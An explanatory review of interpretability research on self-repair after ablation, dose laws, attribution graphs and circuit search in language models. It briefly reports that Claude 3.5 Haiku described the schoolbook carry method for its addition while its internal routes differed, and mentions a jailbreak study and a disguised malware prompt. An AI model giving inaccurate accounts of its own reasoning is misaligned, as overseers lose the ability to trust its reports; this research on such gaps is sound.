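When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backups copy it more. McDougall and colleagues also removed the part of the signal reaching the backups that encodes the prediction of the right name. Most backups hardly changed, so they must respond mainly to something else that the name movers write.

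### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu later gave counterweights a much larger role in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026). They argue that opposition already present in the intact model is the single explanation for self-repair. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, and a component that switches on after damage can give the same two readings as one that always responds in proportion to a signal. They therefore varied the signal by degrees.

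In one experiment, four models classified short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Each model's score was its margin, the average logit of the tokens for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong one. The analysis included only pairs in which the model classified both statements correctly.

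In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for more than half of the verdict. The table shows what happened when the researchers replaced these neurons' values with those from the partner statement. Each margin is summed over a true statement and its false partner.

| Model | Core neurons | Margin before | Margin after swap | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
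| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

This concentration is striking because each of these models has hundreds of thousands of neurons. But parts of the model outside the core also contribute to the verdict. In the three models where Ahmad and colleagues checked true and false statements separately, the average verdict was still right after the swap.

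To vary the signal, they set a core neuron to some value v and defined the dose as

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the full signal for the wrong verdict.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0 for both. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which doubles the correct signal. So zero ablation does not necessarily remove a neuron's signal about the answer. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 on individual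 pairs. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore come from uncontrolled doses.

### The dose law

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much each later unit contributes at a given dose. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement at the matching dose, let everything after it react, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Between −1 and +1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

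E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, *own* is what the unit contributes when the core gives no signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay.

A hypothetical unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes 1 − 3λ logits to the right verdict. In the intact model λ is 1, so the unit lowers the verdict's score by 2. Removing the core's signal sets λ to 0, and the unit then raises the score by 1. The unit follows the same rule in both states, and the 3 logits of repair come entirely from the loss of the signal it counteracts. An experimenter who compares only these two states can't distinguish this from a unit that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone, but intermediate doses can. At λ = 0.5 the rule gives −0.5, whereas the switching unit would still contribute −2.

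Real counterweights often keep the same sign throughout this range. The strongest one in Qwen has own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16, so it contributes −2.95 logits in the intact model and −1.79 when the core gives no signal. The neuron opposes the right verdict in both cases, but it does so by 1.16 logits less without the core's signal, and that reduction is the repair.

Ahmad and colleagues looked for units to test by searching the weights for output directions that make words for truth and falsity more or less likely. They found 81 in the layers after the core, most of them belonging to single MLP neurons. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. This proportion is weak evidence about networks in general, because the search favoured directions with an obvious link to truth words.

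Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance in new experiments at +0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. Joining the measured points on either side predicted the new results better, so the true response is slightly curved. The test gives good evidence that the response is gradual and weaker evidence that it is exactly linear. Beyond −1 the response levels off and the linear law no longer holds.

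Before any experiment, a unit's weights partly predict how strongly it will respond. The more closely its input weights align with what the core writes, the steeper its slope tends to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. This alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also correlates about as strongly with how much the unit contributes in the intact model, so it isn't a specific measure of compensation.

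The size of the repair varies greatly between models. In Gemma, after a full swap of the core, a single counterweight restored 17 per cent of the lost margin on true statements and 25 per cent on false ones. The equivalent counterweight in Llama supplied less than 2 per cent of the margin that survived on true statements, so a law that fits Llama's counterweights very well can still explain little of how Llama withstands the swap.

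Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They gradually swapped name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten later heads in the known circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

Apart from this check, the evidence comes from one task and one token, the verdict. It doesn't show whether the same law describes compensation while a model writes a longer answer, where it is much less clear what counts as the opposite signal.

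### Recruited or released?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases opposition that was already there. Gong and colleagues, studying the same circuit, describe its backup heads as dormant components that become active after damage. They disagree partly over terminology. Both groups find a gradual response, so neither result supports a sudden switch.

Under the dose law, any unit with a negative slope (γ) is a counterweight, whatever it does in the intact model. For example, a unit with own = 4 and γ = −3 contributes +1 normally and +4 when the core gives no signal. It supports the answer in both cases, but more after damage, which is how Gong and colleagues would describe a backup. A real example is a direction in Mistral with own = 0.30 and γ = −0.08, which adds 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model. The seven IOI heads include five documented backups and head 10.0,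 which is itself a name mover. Their negative slopes show that they respond to the other name movers, but not that they opposed the right name before the damage.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Together, the documented backups contributed about three times as much after Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. Yet two of them, heads 10.1 and 10.6, had no measurable slope in the main dose experiment, although they had one under a different choice of reference. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their law does not describe a unit that barely responds in the intact model and activates only under ablation, and that their results do not rule out such units.

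In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues made the clearest attempt to separate the two explanations by ablating the heads that retrieve the right name. In GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads normally subtract 0.41 logits from the right name's margin, and ablating ten retrieval heads reduced this by 0.32. The backup response was larger than that reduction, and at least twice as large when they ablated twenty or more heads.

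They then ablated retrieval heads that contributed about 0.8 logits in six Pythia models and prevented the responses. They first held the outputs of the heads that had responded most at their normal values, then held those of the suppressing heads as well. The figures show how much the margin fell, so a negative number means the ablated model did better than the intact one.

| Model | Removed | Lost, all free to respond | Lost, backups held | Lost, both held |
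|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In every model, the responses of both the backups and the suppressing heads helped preserve the answer. The suppressing heads mattered far more in the 410M model, where holding the backups fixed lowered the answer's score by 0.15 logits and holding the suppressing heads fixed too lowered it by another 0.65. The backups mattered more in the 12B model, where the drops were 0.30 for the backups and a further 0.14 for the suppressing heads. The balance does not shift steadily with size, since the 1.4B model relied more on backups and the 6.9B model more on suppressing heads.

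The two largest models also repaired much less overall, partly because they had less suppression to remove. Suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and only 0.2 in the intact 12B model.

These results count against the view that release explains everything, but they may overstate recruitment. Gupta and colleagues named only two suppressing heads in each Pythia model and chose the backups by how much their contributions rose, so a head that weakly opposed the right name and then opposed it less could count as a backup. They also removed the retrieval heads' output from the backups' input while leaving it in place everywhere else, and the backups barely responded. The backups seem to react to changes elsewhere in the network rather than to the missing output. A simple fixed link from core to counterweight doesn't capture this.

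The difference between a counterweight that relaxes and a backup that contributes more affects whether redundancy shows that a model has several ways to reach an answer. When a counterweight relaxes, it subtracts less from the logits, but another component must still supply the right token. A head that copies a name and a later head that reduces the copying can both belong to one procedure. A growing positive contribution from a backup is better evidence of another route, although the backup may run the same step again.

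### Thirty per cent or less than five?

Rushing and Nanda credit normalisation with restoring around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues attribute no more than 4.5 per cent of the compensation they studied to normalisation. The two figures measure different things after different interventions.

Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which usually shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal for one verdict with a signal for the other. In the two-entry example, ablation turned (8, 6) into (6, 6). A swap might move the 2 from the first entry to the second and give (6, 8), which still has length 10, so normalisation does not rescale the components. In the real models, the stream sometimes grew as the swap became stronger, and normalisation then reduced every component's contribution.

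The percentages also have different denominators. The 30 per cent is a share of what the head added before it was ablated, while the 4.5 per cent is a share of the change in one later unit's contribution. The 4.5 per cent is also the largest value from twelve comparisons, which cover three units, each in a different model. In six of those comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution the wrong way.

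Ahmad and colleagues accept that their result doesn't carry over to deletion, and they would still hold normalisation fixed as a control there. Gong and colleagues did use deletion, and about 80 per cent of the growth in the IOI backups' ablation effects remained when normalisation was fixed. Rescaling therefore contributes to repair after ordinary ablations, but its contribution in that circuit is minor.

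### Why training might produce compensation

Training never rewards a model for performing well after an ablation, so the ability to compensate is probably a side effect, either of something useful in the intact model or of something with no use.

Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, while calling it speculative. On this view, each layer treats the residual stream as a draft of the answer and tries to reduce the remaining error. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) traces the argument to work on image classifiers and extends it to any network that adds each layer's output to a running sum. If h is the stream and F(h) is what a layer adds, the loss changes by approximately

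F(h) · ∇L(h)

where ∇L(h) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The hypothesis is that this product is reliably negative, so that each layer moves the stream towards a better prediction. Self-repair would then need no special machinery. If an early head fails to copy the name, the error remains, and a later head that can copy names will reduce it.

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* that the residual stream follows a path of decreasing loss, as predicted. This is a weak test, because a fixed sequence of specialised steps could also bring the model's prediction closer to the answer at each layer.

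Rushing and Nanda offer more specific evidence. They fed the output of some heads back into those heads' input. The more of its own output one head in GPT-2 medium received, the less it contributed, as if it had received an early signal that the job was finished. In GPT-2 small, they also gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to copy names. So the backups can evidently do the name movers' job, and they respond to much the same cue.

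As evidence against the hypothesis, the same authors report their impression that self-repair does not occur for induction heads or for heads that attend to the previous token. Newer results complicate this for induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating a model's five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of its gain from repeated text, with the least damage in the larger GPT-2 models. The limited damage in those models need not be due to repair, because many other heads may already share the work before any ablation.

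*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, cites self-repair as support for iterative inference. Self-repair is some evidence for that hypothesis, which predicts it. But the counterweight and rescaling explanations also predict self-repair, so observing it isn't enough to distinguish between them.

Calibration better explains counterweights. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Raising a prediction from 99 to 99.9 per cent reduces this penalty by only 0.009 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the penalty rises by 2.3 because every alternative has become ten times less likely. The extra confidence lowers the average penalty only if the model is wrong less than about once in 250 such predictions. A component that weakens strong predictions can therefore be useful,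 and its opposing effect will shrink whenever an ablation removes the prediction it was weakening.

Head 10.7 fits this description. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident, while 10.7 makes it less so. That finding would lead one to expect more overconfidence when 10.7's direct effect is removed, but they report that removing it turned the model from overconfident to underconfident.

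McDougall and colleagues warn that the effect on calibration may be incidental. The head may instead exist to stop earlier layers from copying words too readily, such as by completing "All's fair in love and" with "love".

Gupta and colleagues looked for signs of such a correction by reading the prediction after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's margin rose above its final value and then fell, as though late layers were correcting an overshoot. In the two largest, the margin peaked at the output, and those models also had little suppression to release. Across training checkpoints of four models, suppression broadly grew and shrank with the overshoot. This fits the idea that suppression develops as a correction, but nobody has tested it by intervening during training. The size of the overshoot also depends on how one reads the intermediate predictions.

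Some self-repair is a by-product of normalisation, which rescales any stream it receives, whether or not the result helps. Rushing and Nanda suggest that other cases may be similar, because ablation puts a network into internal states that no real input produces. That can't be the whole explanation for counterweights, which measurably oppose the answer in undamaged models. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in versions of their four models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the opposition develops while a model learns to predict text.

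## Several routes to one answer in an intact model

Ablation shows what a model can do after damage. To find out whether an undamaged model already uses several routes to one answer, researchers have to trace what its components contribute during an ordinary run. Some of the early evidence came from simple factual prompts, where no component seemed to pick out the right answer by itself.

### Facts as sums

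Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured each attention head's direct effect on the logits and split it into the part that came from reading the subject (the Colosseum) and the part that came from reading the relation ("is in the country of").

Some heads get more than ten times as much of their direct effect from the subject as from the relation. These subject heads promote words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome", regardless of the relation in the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote countries in general, including Italy and Spain, and their output barely changes with the subject, although preliminary results suggest that it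 changes more in larger models. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also promote many possible answers to the relation.

Suppose the subject heads add 3 logits each to "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads add 3 each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 6 and the other two have 3. Without the subject heads, "Italy" would only tie with "Spain", and without the relation heads it would tie with "Rome". In logits, the two groups behave like the ADDER pair in the toy table, but the right answer wins only when both are present, which is more like the AND pair. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif, in which components of different kinds each raise the right answer's logit, and their sum favours it even if none of them would rank it first alone.

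The two groups are not redundant, because they supply different information. Heads within one group might still replace each other, but most of the evidence is about direct effects, which can't show whether they do.

The same work points out that Wang and colleagues' answer margin for name completion compares only the two names, so the effect of any component that promotes both equally cancels out. Their circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. Likewise, a score that compared only "Italy" with "Spain" would miss the relation heads in the example above.

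### How an attribution graph works

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing such routes in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, which maps the intermediate steps behind one output on one prompt.

They begin by replacing the MLP neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things and are therefore hard to interpret. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to imitate the MLP layers using features. These are units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones:

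imitated output of MLP layer l = Σ (activation of feature × its output vector for layer l)

The sum runs over every feature at layer l or earlier. Training penalises the transcoder for imitating the layers badly and for using many features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active at a typical token.

The features reproduce the original model's activity imperfectly, so the researchers add an error term wherever the two differ. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each position) and the normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that one prompt.

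Freezing these parts also makes the links easy to measure. Each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and the size of a link is

link from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a Texas feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a feature that promotes "Austin", it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20 per cent. They then group related features by hand.

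At this point the graph is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers set a group of features in the original model to a negative multiple of their usual activation and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. It might identify Texas as the state and then find its capital, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

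The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote capital cities in general. The Texas and capital-city features then together promote "Austin". The shortcut runs from the Dallas features to the features that promote "Austin", without going through the Texas features.

The evidence for the two-step route is strong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested it by suppressing features. Setting the Dallas features to minus two times their usual activation also weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for capital cities. The model then named other state capitals, giving Albany a probability of 34 per cent and Sacramento 33 per cent. Suppressing the Texas features reduced the probability of "Austin" from 98 per cent to 6 per cent or less.

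The researchers also suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place, taken from a similar prompt. The original prompt still mentioned Dallas.

| Features activated in place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
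| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

In each case the model gave the capital of the new place. One would expect this if the Texas features represent an intermediate quantity, "which state", that later steps use to find a capital. Places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features are less suited to a circuit for states.

The evidence for the shortcut is much weaker. Suppressing the Dallas features removes the start of both routes, so it can't distinguish between them. Suppressing the Texas features leaves the start of the shortcut intact, yet "Austin" almost disappears from the output. With the California features active, Haiku gives "Sacramento" a probability of nearly 1, even though the Dallas features are still present.

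These results don't prove that the shortcut is useless, because a negative multiple reverses a signal instead of just removing it, like the doses below zero in the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues. The Texas features may therefore have been pushing against "Austin". A better test of redundancy would set the Texas features to zero in one run, cut only the shortcut in another, and do both in a third. If the model still answered "Austin" after either change alone but not after both, the routes would be an OR pair.

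The shortcut might also be partly a product of the method. A cross-layer feature can write to many later layers, so it can skip steps that the real model takes. On a prompt that begins "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the causal structure and would hide any back-and-forth between features for Copenhagen and Denmark. Similarly, if Dallas nearly always activates Texas in the real model, a Dallas feature could learn to write the later effects of Texas directly, and the graph would show a shortcut even though Haiku has only the longer route.

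Haiku's graph for this prompt also contains a late feature that becomes active when "Austin" is the likely next word and lowers the logit of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues often see such features in late layers and suspect that the features regulate the model's confidence, though they are unsure of the exact role.

### Two routes to 95

Haiku's routes for adding two-digit numbers carry different information. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one route estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. The other route uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. A more detailed diagram by Ameisen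 and colleagues has a third route of intermediate precision.

Neither of the two main routes is enough alone. A last digit of 5 leaves twenty possible sums of two numbers below 100, from 5 to 195, and an estimate of "about 92" fits several neighbouring numbers. If the model chose the sum ending in 5 that was closest to its estimate, the estimate would have to be within 5 of the true sum. When the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 would give the right answer, but an estimate of 89 would give 85.

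The last-digit route resembles a memorised table of one-digit sums, and there is a mathematical reason why it needs one. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold. Let f(a, b) be the total input to some feature when the last digits are a and b, and suppose each digit makes its own separate contribution. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the table entries supply the missing step. A unified algorithm would face the same constraint, so the large number of table entries isn't in itself a sign of an ensemble of heuristics.

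When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6 = 12, so they warn against reading much into the exact digits. The effects on other features are more informative. Suppressing the features for either last digit shut down the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact, while suppressing those for the rough sizes did the reverse.

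The model also uses the table entries outside arithmetic prompts. The feature for 6 + 9 becomes active in lists of astronomical measurements and in academic citations when predicting the next number requires that sum. In one citation, the model has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

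When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features for size and last digit as before. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of the routes it uses.

### Dividing the work or duplicating it

Both examples involve parallel routes, but only the Dallas routes could be redundant. The shortcut and the route through Texas lead to the same answer, so either might be enough if the other failed. In the addition example, each route supplies something the other lacks, so suppressing the last-digit route leaves only an estimate with no reliable last digit.

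A unified algorithm can also divide a task this way. The method taught in schools, for example, works out the last digit separately from the tens. Haiku's method differs because it pairs an exact last digit with a rough estimate. Ameisen and colleagues regard this as a combination of heuristics, which agrees with one of several earlier accounts of arithmetic in language models. Their conclusion depends on what the two routes compute, because either a unified algorithm or a combination of heuristics could use two routes.

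Factual recall also seems to be split between routes. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a small 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for which it gives "basketball" a probability of 65 per cent. One route starts from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from Michael Jordan, promotes "basketball" and lowers "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either route had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a much smaller effect on the other route. This adds a causal test to the additive picture from Pythia and suggests that both routes matter and are largely independent.

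A route can also matter more than its share of the total suggests. Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to have certain quirks, including putting chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for the trained quirks contributed only weakly, and several routes that didn't depend on them contributed more. Yet suppressing the quirk features changed the answer to "vegetables". The stronger routes were evidently not enough to produce "Chocolate", at least when the weak one was pushed in the opposite direction.

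Lindsey and colleagues call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception" and report several routes on almost every prompt they investigated. They include routes that compete as well as routes that cooperate. In their study of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, one circuit favoured complying with the request and another favoured refusing. This is good evidence that several things usually happen at once inside Haiku, but little evidence of how often one route could replace another, which is what redundancy requires.

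### Routes in the model or in the tool

The prompts in these studies aren't representative. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provide satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in these examples, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. A behaviour with one dominant route may be easier or harder to trace than one with several, so the successes don't establish how common parallel routes are.

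Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but leaves out the crucial step, in which a head finds the word that followed "Aunt" before. A graph of this kind also wouldn't explain how the name movers in GPT-2 small choose the right name, because they choose it by attending to it.

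Ameisen and colleagues keep attention fixed in their suppression tests too, so the model can't respond by attending somewhere else, as backup heads do when the name movers are gone. This makes the effect of each route easier to isolate, but it prevents some of the self-repair that an ordinary ablation would trigger. A large drop in such a test shows that a route contributes to the answer, but the model might have lost less if its attention had been free to change. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they would miss a fully dormant backup.

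Error terms hide other routes. In Haiku, the features miss about 22 per cent of the MLP layers' activity, by a normalised measure, and the graph includes the missing part as error terms without showing what produced it. On one prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the activity at the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

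Even without large errors, the replacement model may do things differently from the original. With its MLP layers replaced by features and no error corrections, the 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original in only about half of a set of test cases. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short links are more trustworthy than long chains. Still, the estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature, so the graphs contain information about the original model.

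The number of routes may depend on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features tended to become more specific as the transcoder grew. A single general step in the model can therefore appear as many narrow features, as an ensemble of heuristics would. Grouping the features by hand reduces this problem, but the result then depends on the researchers' judgment.

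For example, the interpretability company Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to GPT-2 small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it.

Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and found several that are clearly relevant to the task. One strongly suppresses years below about 15 and promotes later ones. But some features behave differently from the neurons. The feature that most influences the answer 18 favours large numbers whatever the starting year, and can promote 62 even when the war began in 90. Another responds only to starting years between 6 and 14. The replication supports the claim that the method can find relevant parts of a computation,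 but also suggests that the transcoder may divide the computation differently from the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. In the Dallas example, an obvious alternative is that Haiku uses only the two-step route and the transcoder adds the shortcut. The swapping tests rule out a model that uses only the shortcut, but not this alternative.

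Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its historical aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. His reasons include a growing need to monitor reasoning that models don't write down and to investigate misbehaviour, so the change isn't in itself a judgement on attribution graphs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

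In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in modern models are understandable without a second network to untangle them. If this holds for models like Haiku, researchers could look for the Dallas shortcut in the model's own neurons. A shortcut found there could not be an artifact of the cross-layer transcoder.

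## Many different circuits for one task

An attribution graph traces the routes to an answer on a single prompt, while automated circuit search looks for a circuit that covers a whole task. If a model had one mechanism per task, repeated searches should return roughly the same circuit. Two studies from mid-2026 found that the circuits can be very different. One concluded that language models contain many competing mechanisms for the same task, and the other concluded that the searches had sampled one mechanism in different ways.

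### How a search finds a circuit

A circuit search starts from a graph of the model. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge links two components if the later one takes as input what the earlier one added to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies from there.

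The best-known search algorithm is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method from Conmy and colleagues that works back from the output one edge at a time. If C is the set of edges still in place, ACDC cuts edge e for good when

KL(model, C without e) − KL(model, C) < τ

where KL is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, and τ is a threshold that the researchers choose. A higher threshold gives a smaller but less faithful circuit. Small losses also add up. In one search on Pythia-1.4B, the threshold was about 0.0006, but the finished circuit was 0.50 away from the full model.

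Some newer methods learn which edges to keep. They give every edge a score and use gradient descent to adjust all the scores together until the high-scoring edges can do the task alone.

Researchers have generally treated the circuit they find as *the* circuit for a task. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC by how well it recovered circuits already found by hand. Other benchmarks use transformers built to run a known program, or reward the smallest circuit that works. The field overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes ACDC as removing connections until "only a clean, logical, and interpretable circuit remains".

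### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this expectation on networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different parts of the network reproduced its output perfectly. There were also several consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates.

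They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has more than one algorithm, for example:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas use different intermediate quantities. When both inputs are 1, "a OR b" is 1, but both bracketed quantities in the second formula are 0. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms using interchange interventions. The same network got a perfect score for both, and for each algorithm, several groups of neurons could play the required parts. A perfect score on an interchange test therefore doesn't always show which algorithm a network uses.

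XOR has only four possible inputs, so matching its outputs is a weak test of an explanation. Language tasks have far more inputs, but the usual score is almost as weak a test. On the IOI task, a circuit succeeds whenever it gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in the sentence.

### Two circuits with 4 per cent overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits, mostly in GPT-2 small. They required each circuit to work with every other edge set to zero, and call a circuit that meets this stricter standard a "sheaf". Their search learns a number l for each edge and converts it into a value σ(l) between 0 and 1, which acts roughly as the probability of keeping the edge. Once they had found a circuit R, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

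loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

overlap = (1 / number of edges in the model) × Σ σ(l), summed over the edges in R

The other three terms penalise a circuit that gets the task wrong, uses many edges, or leaves the rest of the model able to do the task. The λs set the weight of each penalty.

| IOI in GPT-2 small | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
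| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of all the edges that appear in either. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, the overlap was between 5 and 11 per cent, and every circuit scored above 91 per cent.

The two circuits share about twice as many edges as the roughly 46 that two random sets of these sizes would share, though Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the 4.1 per cent overlap as close to chance. Without the penalty, the circuits found from two different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 per cent, so the search evidently tends to select certain edges, and the penalty steers it towards others. Each circuit uses about 70 per cent of the nodes. Of the nodes used by at least one circuit, 64 per cent are in both, so A and B largely connect the same components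 in different ways.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that such circuits are all active in the undamaged model, unlike backup heads, which matter mainly after an ablation. The accuracies in the last row of the table are hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. If A and B were like the two heads of an OR pair, the model would still work without A. But with A removed, the model does slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or B works only when most of the model is switched off. The completeness penalty favours circuits that the model needs, so this search was unlikely to find two circuits that could replace each other.

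Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the search 20 times and found circuits that averaged 929 edges and 99.6 per cent accuracy. Together the circuits used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers take this shrinking overlap as evidence against a common mechanism. However, 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 shared edges alone reached more than 90 per cent accuracy.

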